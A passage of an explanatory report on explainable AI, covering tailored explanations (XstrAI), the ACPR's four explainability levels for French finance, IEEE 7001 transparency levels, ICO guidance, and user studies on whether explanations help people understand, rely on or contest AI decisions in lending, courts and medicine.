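XstrAI's patient versions were the judges' favourites but the least accurate of its texts. The researchers used another language model to work out whether each text described factors as raising or lowering the risk, and compared the results with the SHAP values. XstrAI's clinician and data scientist versions scored a perfect 1.00. Its patient versions scored 0.70, while the role prompts for patients scored 0.99. Some of this gap may come from texts that left the direction vague rather than reversing it. Even so, the Reviewer's check did not make the patient versions as clear about direction as those from a simple prompt.

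XstrAI's patient versions weren't especially simple either. They required about 12 years of schooling to read, by a standard readability formula, while the patient texts produced by one of the role prompts required about 10.

XstrAI also changes the order of the factors for patients. It moves factors a person can change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.6 places, and others, such as age, down by 0.3. Musicco and colleagues defend this as a legitimate way to adapt an explanation, and a patient may well care more about weight than age. But a patient who sees weight at the top could conclude that it matters most, or that losing weight would lower the predicted risk, which SHAP values don't show. The Reviewer forbids lifestyle advice, but patients can still infer it from the order of the list.

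The patient versions leave out the patient's recorded values to make the text easier to read. Leaving out the recorded figures would be a serious problem in a loan letter, because the applicant needs them to spot mistakes.

A bank could prevent much of this by deciding which facts every version has to keep, such as the recorded values and the direction of each factor. It could also run the researchers' test of direction on each letter before sending it. These steps still wouldn't fix a misleading record. Models A and B give the refused applicant the same score and SHAP values, so a system like XstrAI couldn't detect that the applicant needs different advice under each model.

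### When the reader gets the wrong version

Tailoring also goes wrong if the bank misjudges the reader. A refused applicant may be a statistician, and a loan officer may have a degree in computer science. Dhar and colleagues note that people in the same job differ too. A senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may have very different amounts of time for an explanation and different views of automation.

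In XstrAI's results, judges ranked text tailored to the wrong reader far below generic text. On the scale used, the average system scores 0, and a score of 1 means about a 73% chance of beating it. The patient version scored 6.27 when the judges ranked texts for patients, but -4.88 when they ranked texts for data scientists. Generic texts mostly stayed near the average for every audience.

The bank could let applicants correct the guess by sending them the plain version by default and offering the others on request. It could also ask what they want to know, as Liao and colleagues' approach suggests, since a person's question is easier to find out than their level of expertise. The chatbot that Xuan and colleagues tested worked similarly, giving an explanation suited to each question.

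### When some readers end up knowing less

Explanations can be unfair even when all readers get the version meant for them. Dhar and colleagues point out that developers and validators usually have access to a model's details, while patients and applicants often get vague reasons. They call this epistemic inequality, meaning that some people are much better placed to know things than others. A bank, for example, has an advantage in any dispute with an applicant, because its staff know what the model did and the applicant has only a short letter.

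Rewriting an explanation in simpler words for applicants can remove much of its information. The patient versions in XstrAI show this loss, although XstrAI was built on the common idea that a simpler version can contain the same information. Most applicants may not need the details, but those who want to challenge a refusal need more than those who just want to move on, and the bank can't tell them apart in advance.

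Lenders have better reasons for withholding some information. Tomsett and colleagues mention other people's personal data, the owner's intellectual property, and the risk of gaming. Gaming is a real concern if applicants can lie about a feature without the bank noticing, but it is a much weaker reason to hide features the bank verifies, since an applicant who pays off a debt after reading the letter really has less debt.

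Sending everybody the full technical file would not make them equal either, because the legal experts State and colleagues studied struggled with SHAP explanations, and most applicants would probably find them harder still. It would be fairer to send the short letter and let the applicant or their adviser ask for the fuller explanation of the case that the bank's staff can see.

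## How do published schemes match depth to reader and risk?

Even if applicants can ask for more detail, the bank has to decide what to send them first and what to give its own staff and auditors from the start. Several public bodies have published schemes to help with these decisions. The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, released one in June 2020 after workshops with financial firms. In Télécom Paris' *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (2020), the researcher Astrid Bertrand described the scheme as the most detailed guidance of its kind that she had seen for financial services. The ACPR published it as a discussion document, so no firm had to follow it.

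### The French supervisor's four levels

Dupont and colleagues, who wrote the document, give every explanation a level from 1 to 4:

| Level | Question it answers | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What does the algorithm do, and what is it for? | Watch how its outputs change with its inputs, or read an information sheet about it |
| 2. Justification | Why does it produce this result? | Simplify findings from levels 3 and 4, perhaps with a counterfactual, or train the model to give reasons itself |
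| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | Apply methods such as SHAP or LIME, and analyse the structure of the model and its data |
| 4. Replication | How can someone prove that it works correctly? | Review the code line by line, and examine all the data and the model's parameters |

Model A, the invented loan model with two features, shows how the levels differ. At level 1, the bank would state that the model scores applications on income and savings and approves those scoring 0.55 or more. At level 2, the bank would tell the refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income and savings had both been high. A level 3 explanation would contain the SHAP values, -0.175 for income and -0.125 for savings. At level 4, someone would rebuild the model from the bank's code and loan records and check that it produced the same four scores.

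For replication, Dupont and colleagues aim to reproduce the model's behaviour exactly without having to understand it, because a full understanding of a deep neural network may be impossible. Even a black box could therefore meet the highest level, as Télécom Paris points out. Some firms in the workshops had already built their algorithms in two or three programming languages, a precaution engineers take with critical software.

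Level 4 is still hard to reach. Even a simple regression relies on third-party software libraries, which a reviewer will struggle to inspect, or cannot inspect at all if the code is secret. Dupont and colleagues mention that common components could be certified in advance, as some security software is.

### Who gets which level

In the ACPR scheme, the right level depends mainly on the reader and on the risk of letting AI take over a process that people used to control. Customers need simple explanations. Staff who monitor the system need to know whether it meets its business goals, and auditors need technical detail. Dupont and colleagues suggest levels for four uses:

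| Use of AI | Reader | Main risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an insurance payout | Customer | Dissatisfied customer | 1 |
| | Internal control | Breach of contract, financial loss | 2 |
| | Auditor | Breach of contract, financial loss | 3 |
| Pre-filling an insurance quote | Customer | Misinformation, discrimination | 2 |
| | Internal control or internal auditor | Misinformation, discrimination | 3 |
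| Calculating a solvency margin | Validation team | Wrong solvency figure, breach of rules | 4 |
| | Board | Wrong solvency figure, breach of rules | 2 |
| Raising alerts for asset freezes | Analyst who reviews the alerts | None, if the analyst works as before | 1 |
| | Internal control | Missed or false alerts | 2 |
| | Auditor | Missed or false alerts | 3 |

A solvency margin is the capital a firm holds against unexpected losses. An error in the margin could threaten the whole firm, so the validation team gets a level 4 explanation. The board faces the same risk but gets a level 2 explanation, because it only has to approve the model.

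In these examples, the level depends more on the reader than on the risk. Auditors always get level 3, and customers get level 1 or 2. The customer's level is higher for the quote than for the payout because insurers have to tell customers why they are offering a particular product. In the workshop on quotes, the insurer filled in a home insurance form with guesses about the customer, such as whether they owned valuables. It first ticked the valuables option for everyone, and 60% of customers unticked it. A customer who doesn't know that a model filled in the form could easily miss a mistake and make a false declaration to the insurer.

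Bertrand's commentary gives a simpler version of the scheme, in which consumers get level 1 and auditors typically need level 4. In the ACPR's own table, only the validation team gets level 4.

### What the industry thought

The ACPR received 26 written replies to its request for comments, from banks, technology suppliers, consultants, trade associations and academics. Dupont (2020), in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*, reports that respondents broadly accepted the four levels but had doubts about most of them individually. Many thought level 1 was useful mainly to people who were curious about a model but had no real need to understand it. They found levels 2 and 3 the most important but hard to tell apart, since a level 2 explanation is often a simplified level 3 one. They saw level 4 as closer to an audit trail, or a test of whether the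 software was built correctly, than to an explanation.

A few respondents questioned whether the levels should be ranked, because the levels seemed to complement one another. Almost all respondents wanted worked examples. One suggestion was to write out what each reader would receive when a loan is refused, from the customer's information notice to the data scientist's explanation.

Several proposed changes to the ACPR's table would have given people more explanation. A customer unhappy with a payout might want to know the reason for it, which requires level 2. One respondent thought explanations for consumers should be at level 2 or 3 by default. Respondents suggested level 3 for the analysts who review asset-freeze alerts, so that the analysts could concentrate on what the model had picked out, and one wanted level 4. Respondents also pointed out that the table had left out the bank customers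 whose assets might be frozen.

Respondents disagreed about counterfactuals. Some lenders keep the exact data behind their scores secret so that applicants can't falsify their answers, and they thought counterfactuals would undermine this secrecy. Another respondent liked counterfactuals because a bank could offer one without revealing how the rest of the model worked.

### A trial on real credit models

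In the summer of 2021 the ACPR tried out explanation methods on nine models from four banks, which predicted credit risk for individual borrowers (Dupont, 2022, *Tech Sprint sur l'explicabilité des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle*). Teams from financial firms and universities could submit a customer's details and see the predicted risk, but could not see the models or their training data. They had one day to work on the problem and another to present their explanations to senior managers from the ACPR and the Banque de France.

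The models used between 7 and 322 features, and the number of features mattered more than the type of algorithm. With many features, teams found it harder to select the relevant ones, and a feature's effect often changed from one local explanation to the next. A bank may therefore gain little from choosing a supposedly simple type of model if it uses hundreds of variables.

Two of the models differed only in their training data. For one of them, one bank had given extra weight to customers who defaulted without any previous banking incident. Comparing the models could have revealed this, because incidents mattered less in the altered model, but the task proved too hard in the time available. An auditor would have more than a day, but the trial still suggests that level 3 methods can describe what a model does without showing that someone trained it on distorted data.

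The teams also had trouble making explanations short. Many grouped related features, such as everything to do with the customer's finances. This gives the reader fewer things to remember, but it can combine features that raise the score with features that lower it. Grouping features that behave alike often worked better. Dupont describes a general trade-off between an explanation's conciseness and its faithfulness to the model. One participant thought each use and audience would need its own measure of conciseness.

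### What became of the scheme

The ACPR has not turned the four levels into a rule. Denis Beau, its designated chairman, called its earlier papers on AI "avenues for consideration" in *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (Beau, 2025). He wrote that the ACPR would gradually have to develop a comprehensive policy that made its expectations clear.

At a meeting with the industry on 1 July 2026, the ACPR announced workshops on AI systems that firms already use, followed by a new discussion paper on explainability in late 2026 or early 2027. The slides from that meeting, ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), distinguish between producing an explanation and how the audience receives it. They also list lessons from the ACPR's earlier work, including the 2021 trial: people too often treat explainability as purely technical, and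 explanations can mislead them. The part on explainability doesn't mention the four levels, so it is unclear whether the new paper will keep them.

### IEEE 7001: a separate scale for each reader

The IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards, took a different approach. Its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems covers robots as well as software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. The ACPR has one scale and places each reader on it, whereas the IEEE wrote a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups:

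- end users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certifiers
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain how the draft works. Each level is a requirement that a system either meets or doesn't. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already had at the time, and the higher levels are meant to push designers further. These are shortened versions of the draft requirements for robots:

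| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual version of the manual | A timed log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
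| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another from level 2 upwards because each adds something to the log. The users' levels are separate, so a company could supply the simulation without the manual.

The published standard, which IEEE (2022) released in March 2022 and offers for free, may differ from these tables. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it has five levels for every group, while the draft had only four for end users. Companies that want to comply should therefore work from the final text.

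### A cleaning robot for hospitals

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the draft with a fictional company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals. Before designing the hospital robot, the company writes down which level each group needs.

Users get levels 1 and 2, which are a manual and an interactive guide. The robot does only a few things and signals them with lights and sounds, so the company sees no need for it to answer questions. The public also gets levels 1 and 2. People in the corridor can see that the robot is a machine and where its sensors are, and they can find out what data it stores.

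Certifiers get level 3, which includes a simulation of the robot as well as descriptions of its design and testing. Accident investigators also get level 3, so the robot logs its main decisions. The company leaves the reasons for those decisions out of the logs because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Lawyers get level 4, with complete records of the company's quality management, ethical risk assessment and governance.

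Winfield and colleagues see value in making the company justify the levels it leaves out. This is a good idea for a bank too, because writing down why applicants don't need a "what if" function might show the bank that it has no good reason to leave it out.

The standard leaves the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment, and a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want companies to report the level reached for each group. A hospital told only that a robot is compliant might be buying one that has a manual but no log.

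### Kinds of explanation instead of levels

In 2020 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published guidance that sorts explanations by subject. It has six kinds:

- *Rationale*: the reasons for the decision.
- *Responsibility*: who is accountable for the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- *Data*: what data went into the system and the decision.
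- *Fairness*: what the organisation did to avoid bias.
- *Safety and performance*: how accurate and reliable the system is.
- *Impact*: how the system may affect the person and society.

An organisation decides which kinds of explanation to put first based on the domain, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. The ICO expects rationale and responsibility to come first in most cases. If a decision is urgent, people may care more about its consequences and whether the system is safe. The type of data matters because people can change their spending but not what a medical scan shows, so an applicant may have more use for detailed reasons than a patient.

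The ICO's scheme suits an applicant who suspects discrimination, because the bank would see that the applicant needs a different kind of explanation. On the ACPR's scale, the bank could send a deeper explanation of the score without addressing that suspicion. The ICO's guidance is not binding, and the ICO placed it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also considers timing. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, separates explanations for use during operation from those for development and post-flight analysis. A pilot needs a little relevant information in time to act on it. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators can spend weeks on a much fuller account. Similarly, a loan officer with a customer waiting needs a short explanation, while the bank's validation team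 can study a more detailed one.

### Weighing the cost

Explanations cost money, and a bank would waste much of it by giving every reader the deepest level. In *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, Beaudouin and colleagues (2020), whose approach Télécom Paris compares to the ACPR's, first consider who will read the explanation, how much harm the system could do and what the law requires. They then look at the available technical methods. Finally, they choose how much global and local explanation to provide, weighing seven kinds of cost, including design work, lost accuracy if the bank has to use a simpler model, and storing records of past decisions. In their view, an explanation is worth providing only if its total benefit to society exceeds its cost.

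The ACPR's scheme overlooks costs such as storage. Télécom Paris notes that keeping the records behind old decisions could be expensive and could conflict with rules on deleting personal data.

The principle is sensible, but it is hard to quantify how much an explanation benefits someone wrongly refused a home loan. The bank also pays most of the costs, while much of the benefit goes to applicants, so a bank that considered only its own finances would explain too little. One replication of the model can protect every applicant the model scores, so the expense is a reason not to repeat the audit for each person, but a weak reason not to do it at all.

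### The four levels applied to the refused loan

The ACPR's table has no row for loan decisions. The following levels are an illustration, based on the uses it does include:

| Reader | Level | What they would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 2 | The main reasons, the figures the bank relied on, and a change that would have led to approval |
| Loan officer | 2 | A ranked list of reasons to compare with the applicant's file |
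| Validation team | 4 | The code and data, to rebuild the model and check its results |
| Auditor | 3 | Explanations of many decisions, tests from outside and the validation team's records |

Someone could apply the same scheme and get different answers. If a refused loan is treated like an insurance payout, the applicant gets only level 1. If the loan officer is treated like the analyst who reviews asset-freeze alerts, the officer also gets only level 1, though some replies to the consultation would support level 3 for the officer. One respondent would reserve level 4 for models that feed into a bank's capital calculations. Under that rule, the validation team might get level 3 for an ordinary loan model. The auditor might need level 4 if the tests gave results that the bank's records could not explain.

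For example, a bank that took part in the ACPR's workshops developed a model to decide on loans for household equipment within five minutes. Its validation team received all the source code and reran the training and testing, which comes close to level 4. The bank chose SHAP for the model's designers, for the staff who monitor it and, later, for employees deciding whether to overrule a refusal, but did not include applicants.

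### One number for several qualities

Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that a single level is "an over-simplification of the quality of an explanation". They say an ideal explanation would be accurate, comprehensive, comprehensible, concise, actionable, robust and reusable for different readers. No explanation can fully have all seven qualities, and an explanation's level doesn't show which ones the bank gave up.

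A deeper explanation can also be less useful. The SHAP values, at level 3, are the same under Model A and Model B, so they can't show the refused applicant which change would work. The advice to raise both income and savings is only at level 2, but following it would get the applicant a loan under Model A. An analyst at level 3 can also use the methods of the lower levels, so they could produce both the SHAP values and the advice. But a bank that sent the applicant only the SHAP values could still describe its explanation as level 3.

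The IEEE's scale for end users handles this case better because it ranks "what if" above "why". An applicant who could ask what would happen under Model B with both high income and high savings would learn that the bank would still refuse them, but they would have to think of asking.

### Whose risk?

The ACPR's table mostly lists risks to the firm. For a customer who receives a payout, the only risk listed is customer satisfaction. A dissatisfied customer is a minor problem for an insurer, but a payout that is too small can leave a family unable to repair its house. If the table had included harm to the customer, level 1 would have been hard to defend.

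Level 1, the lowest, may also be the wrong form of explanation for a customer. Dupont and colleagues recommend model cards and similar documents for this level, but say in an appendix that these documents are too technical for customers. The customer with the payout could therefore be assigned a level whose standard documents were written for engineers. Bertrand also thinks the ACPR underestimated what affected people need, and adds that judges will not feel bound by its levels. The ACPR seems to have changed its position since, because Beau wrote in 2025 that customers must be guaranteed the right to an explanation of the decision.

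The IEEE draft has a similar gap, since none of its five groups is specifically for people whom a system makes decisions about. In the loan case, the end user is probably the loan officer, which leaves the applicant among the general public and bystanders. For that group, the draft mainly requires a system to identify itself as a machine and to give warnings and information about the data it collects. This suits someone who meets a robot in a corridor, but it gives the applicant little more than a notice that the bank uses AI. The applicant's lawyer would be entitled to more, but only after a dispute had begun.

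### Higher levels depend on the methods

Both schemes assume that someone can produce the deeper explanations reliably. The ACPR's level 3 relies on methods that can be unfaithful to the model, and level 2 is often a simplified version of the result. Dupont and colleagues warn that someone can build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP produce reassuring explanations. Respondents to the consultation added that some methods test the model on very improbable cases, or explain two nearly identical cases in completely different ways. They wanted the choice of level to take account of how stable the explanations were, which would be an improvement.

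The bank with the household equipment model said it chose SHAP because it worked for both single decisions and the whole model, was easy to set up, and produced output that users found similar to that of their old model. These are practical advantages, but they don't show that the explanations were faithful.

The IEEE's investigators face the same problem at level 4, where the log records the reasons for each decision. A system that follows written rules can record which rule it applied, but a neural network has no written rules to cite. Another method has to infer its reasons, and an investigator may mistake these inferred reasons for a record of what happened. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters debated whether a system should interpret its own data at all, since this could introduce errors. They also admit that some of the higher levels required techniques that were not yet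 developed enough to apply readily.

For this reason, the plain record at the lower levels can be the more trustworthy evidence. If the bank has stored the applicant's data, the model version, the score and the threshold, an auditor can rerun the decision years later and try any explanation method on it. An auditor who has only the stored reasons cannot check them this way.

### Little evidence on results

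The evidence behind these schemes is mostly expert opinion. The ACPR based its levels on workshops with a few volunteer firms and then asked the industry for comments. In its trial of explanation methods, senior managers judged the presentations, and no refused applicants took part. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the IEEE draft on a fictional teddy bear and vacuum cleaner. Such work can show that a scheme is clear enough to use, but not that it helps customers catch more mistakes or auditors find more faulty models.

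These schemes may help, because a bank that has to list its readers is less likely to forget one. But the ACPR and the IEEE both made such lists and neglected the person affected by the decision. A direct test would give volunteers a mock loan refusal based on a wrong income figure, with an explanation at level 1, 2 or 3, and count how many noticed the error.

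## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system or how clear they find its explanation, because a questionnaire is quicker to run than a count of the mistakes readers catch. But an applicant may trust the bank more after reading its letter and still not notice that the letter states the wrong income.

### Six outcomes that can pull apart

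Experiments on explanations measure several different things:

| Outcome | Typical measure | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can people predict what the model will do? | The officer can guess a new applicant's score |
| Satisfaction | Do they find the explanation clear and useful? | The applicant likes the letter |
| Trust | Do they say the system is reliable? | The applicant believes the bank's model works |
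| Appropriate reliance | Do they follow good advice and reject bad advice? | The officer overrules the model only when it is wrong |
| Decisions | How often are they right? | More good borrowers get loans |
| Ability to contest | Can people with a good case recognise and prove it? | The applicant spots the wrong income figure |

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, splits poor reliance into overreliance, which is how often people decide wrongly when the AI's advice is wrong, and underreliance, which is how often they decide wrongly when its advice is right.

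Suppose a loan officer working alone gets 70 of 100 applications right, and an AI model gets 80 right. The bank adds explanations so persuasive that the officer accepts every recommendation. The officer now makes better decisions, getting 80 right, and probably trusts the model more. But overreliance is 100%, because the officer repeats all 20 of the model's mistakes. If the bank later installs a faulty model that gets only 60 right, and the officer still accepts every recommendation, the officer will do worse than when working alone.

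Many positive results are hard to interpret. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a group of experiments in which people did better with explained advice than with unexplained advice or on their own. But people given explanations were never more accurate than the AI itself in these experiments, so the explanations may simply have persuaded them to follow its advice. In another group of experiments, explanations sometimes helped a person and an AI together do better than either could alone, which requires the person to know when to disagree with the AI.

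### One bedroom, three bathrooms

People who understand a model may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only the predicted price.

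People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. They would have done better to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula could have worked this out, but they corrected the price less than those who couldn't see it.

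The later experiments suggest that this happened because the formula took up attention that people needed for the apartment itself. When participants had to make their own estimates before they saw the model, those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

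Participants in the first three experiments earned a flat fee regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to check carefully. A loan officer has more reason to, but also has customers waiting. A note that the applicant's file is unusual may help the officer more than the model's full formula.

### Can developers write for people unlike themselves?

Explanations for lay people usually come from people with technical training. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) tested how well such people explain AI. They asked 124 students on a graduate course to explain an AI tool that uses a smartphone with a special lens to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Each student had about eight hours of work and a policy to follow.

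The researchers randomly assigned six versions of the policy. Half were short, and half added a detailed list of requirements, including non-technical language at an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. The stated purpose was either to preserve people's dignity or to help people work with the AI, and some versions stated no purpose.

Most students used the explanation software competently but failed to tailor their explanations to the doctors, nurses and patients they had named as users. The researchers judged most of the explanations largely incomprehensible to non-technical readers. The detailed policy led some students to include more information without generally improving the quality. The stated purpose made very little difference.

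The students had two lectures and a lab session on explanation methods but no training in talking to patients, so experienced teams might do better. The researchers also rated the pages' quality themselves, and a patient might have found some pages clearer or less clear than they did. Still, the bank should not assume that telling its developers to "write for the customer" will produce a letter that customers understand, or even one with the right content. In studies that Abba Omar and colleagues cite, and in their own research, users tended not to want technical detail. They cared more about whether a model was involved, what data it used and whether outsiders had audited it.

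### More trust, fewer appeals

Explanations tend to raise trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made simulated loan decisions with two AI systems, one better than the other. Average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic explanation, 3.87 with added context, and 4.22 with an interactive explanation. Novices responded most to whether there was an explanation, while experts' trust matched the quality of each system. If that pattern holds outside the experiment, a bank could reassure its customers about a poor model by explaining it, but its own validation team would be harder to reassure.

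*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes an experiment that University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin ran with 859 British adults. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

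On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Participants also became less inclined to appeal:

| Explanation | Intention to appeal (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling respected, because an explanation signals that the court cares whether they understand what is happening to them. They present the results as good news for the legitimacy of courts.

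An explanation that makes people less inclined to appeal may not help them if the ruling is wrong. A general account of how the AI works cannot show someone whether their own ruling was correct, yet it lowered participants' wish to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation. Since most of the effect appeared without any information about their case, participants seem to have responded mainly to receiving an explanation.

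Suppose 1,000 people lose such cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 40% of the losers appeal, including 40 of those who were wrongly ruled against. If explanations reduce the rate to 30% for everyone, the courts and the losers are spared the expense of 90 appeals against correct rulings, but ten more people have to live with a wrong ruling. A better explanation would discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones. The experiment varied the explanation but not the correctness of the ruling, so it can't show whether explanations have this selective effect or reduce all appeals equally. It also measured only what people said they would do in an imaginary case.

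*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues for letting people contest rulings because this corrects errors and respects their dignity. The explanations in the experiment seem to have supported people's dignity. If they also discouraged justified appeals, they made errors less likely to be corrected.

The same problem could be worse for a bank. In the invented model card described earlier, 55% of the applicants the model refused would have repaid. If a considerate letter made every refused applicant equally less likely to complain, more than half of those it deterred from complaining would have repaid. The bank might then take the drop in complaints as evidence that the letter was working.

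### Doctors with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts use explanations more critically. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

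Each clinician then saw three cases with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also got a heatmap, a kind of saliency map that showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. The table gives the change from 73.0%, in percentage points:

| | Accurate model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
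| Advice only | +2.9 | -11.3 |
| Advice and heatmap | +4.4 | -9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians had lost. That gain could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but they clearly did not protect the clinicians from the bias.

The heatmaps did contain evidence of bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which has no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia. A machine learning engineer might have recognised the problem, as with the image classifier that relied on a watermark in horse photographs. The clinicians knew far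 more about lungs, but to recognise the problem they also had to know that a highlighted bone could mean the model was faulty.

### Other trials with medical decisions

The accurate model in that trial helped a little more with heatmaps than without, but other studies suggest that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice. In the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, only eight studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map brought it to 88.5%, a further increase that was not statistically significant.

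*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a similar pattern among 121 participants. With a standard clinical rule, they identified 10% of the infected patients. With an AI's advice, they identified 60% to 62%, whether the advice came with the contribution of each symptom, similar past cases, or only figures on the system's performance. The performance figures, which belong on a model card, helped participants identify infected patients about as well as explanations of the individual case did.

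*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In this experiment, 101 American radiologists assessed 20 cases each. Some had no AI support, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer.

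Part of this gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, the reasoning still came out ahead. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this comparison also drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

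The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong advice only weakly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with reasoning and 30.6% of the plain ones. They did much worse with a list of possible diagnoses, following its first suggestion in 80% of such cases. Doctors use such lists to keep an open mind, so this format should have suited them particularly well.

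### Data scientists with unfamiliar charts

People who test models can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, along with a tool for explaining it. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

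The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, so the charts showed a strange jump in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed that something was wrong. One remarked that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

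In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, as one would hope, but they were about as willing as the others to call it ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness highly. Those with the additive model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP and found the work less demanding.

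Trials with doctors could use shuffled explanations to test whether an explanation's content helps. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers gave them a shuffled explanation without telling them. If a shuffled explanation helps a doctor as much as a real one, the real one's content can't be what helped.

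More experienced people don't always understand explanations better. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists exploring a dataset with SHAP. The novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the model correctly and the experts 74.2%. Novices studied every chart, while experts skimmed them and used some to check their own ideas. The difference in scores could easily be chance in such a small group, and the questions didn't measure the advantages of the experts' caution. Novices were more at risk of relying too much on the charts.

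### Numbers that mean nothing

Technical training can even make people trust the wrong explanation. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no AI background. All three robots made the same moves as they crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. One gave reasons in plain English, such as that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves, and the third displayed rows of unlabelled numbers.

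The robot used the numbers to choose its next move, but nobody could tell which number belonged to which move. Even so, the AI students ranked this robot as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. People without an AI background had no clear preference on intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues found that both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the students did so more.

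On every measure, including confidence and understandability, the AI students preferred the robot that gave reasons. But those reasons came from a separate program trained to produce what a person might say while making the same moves. The robot used the numbers to choose its moves, so the students' favourite explanation was plausible but not faithful. The explanation that showed the numbers was faithful, but people couldn't read it.

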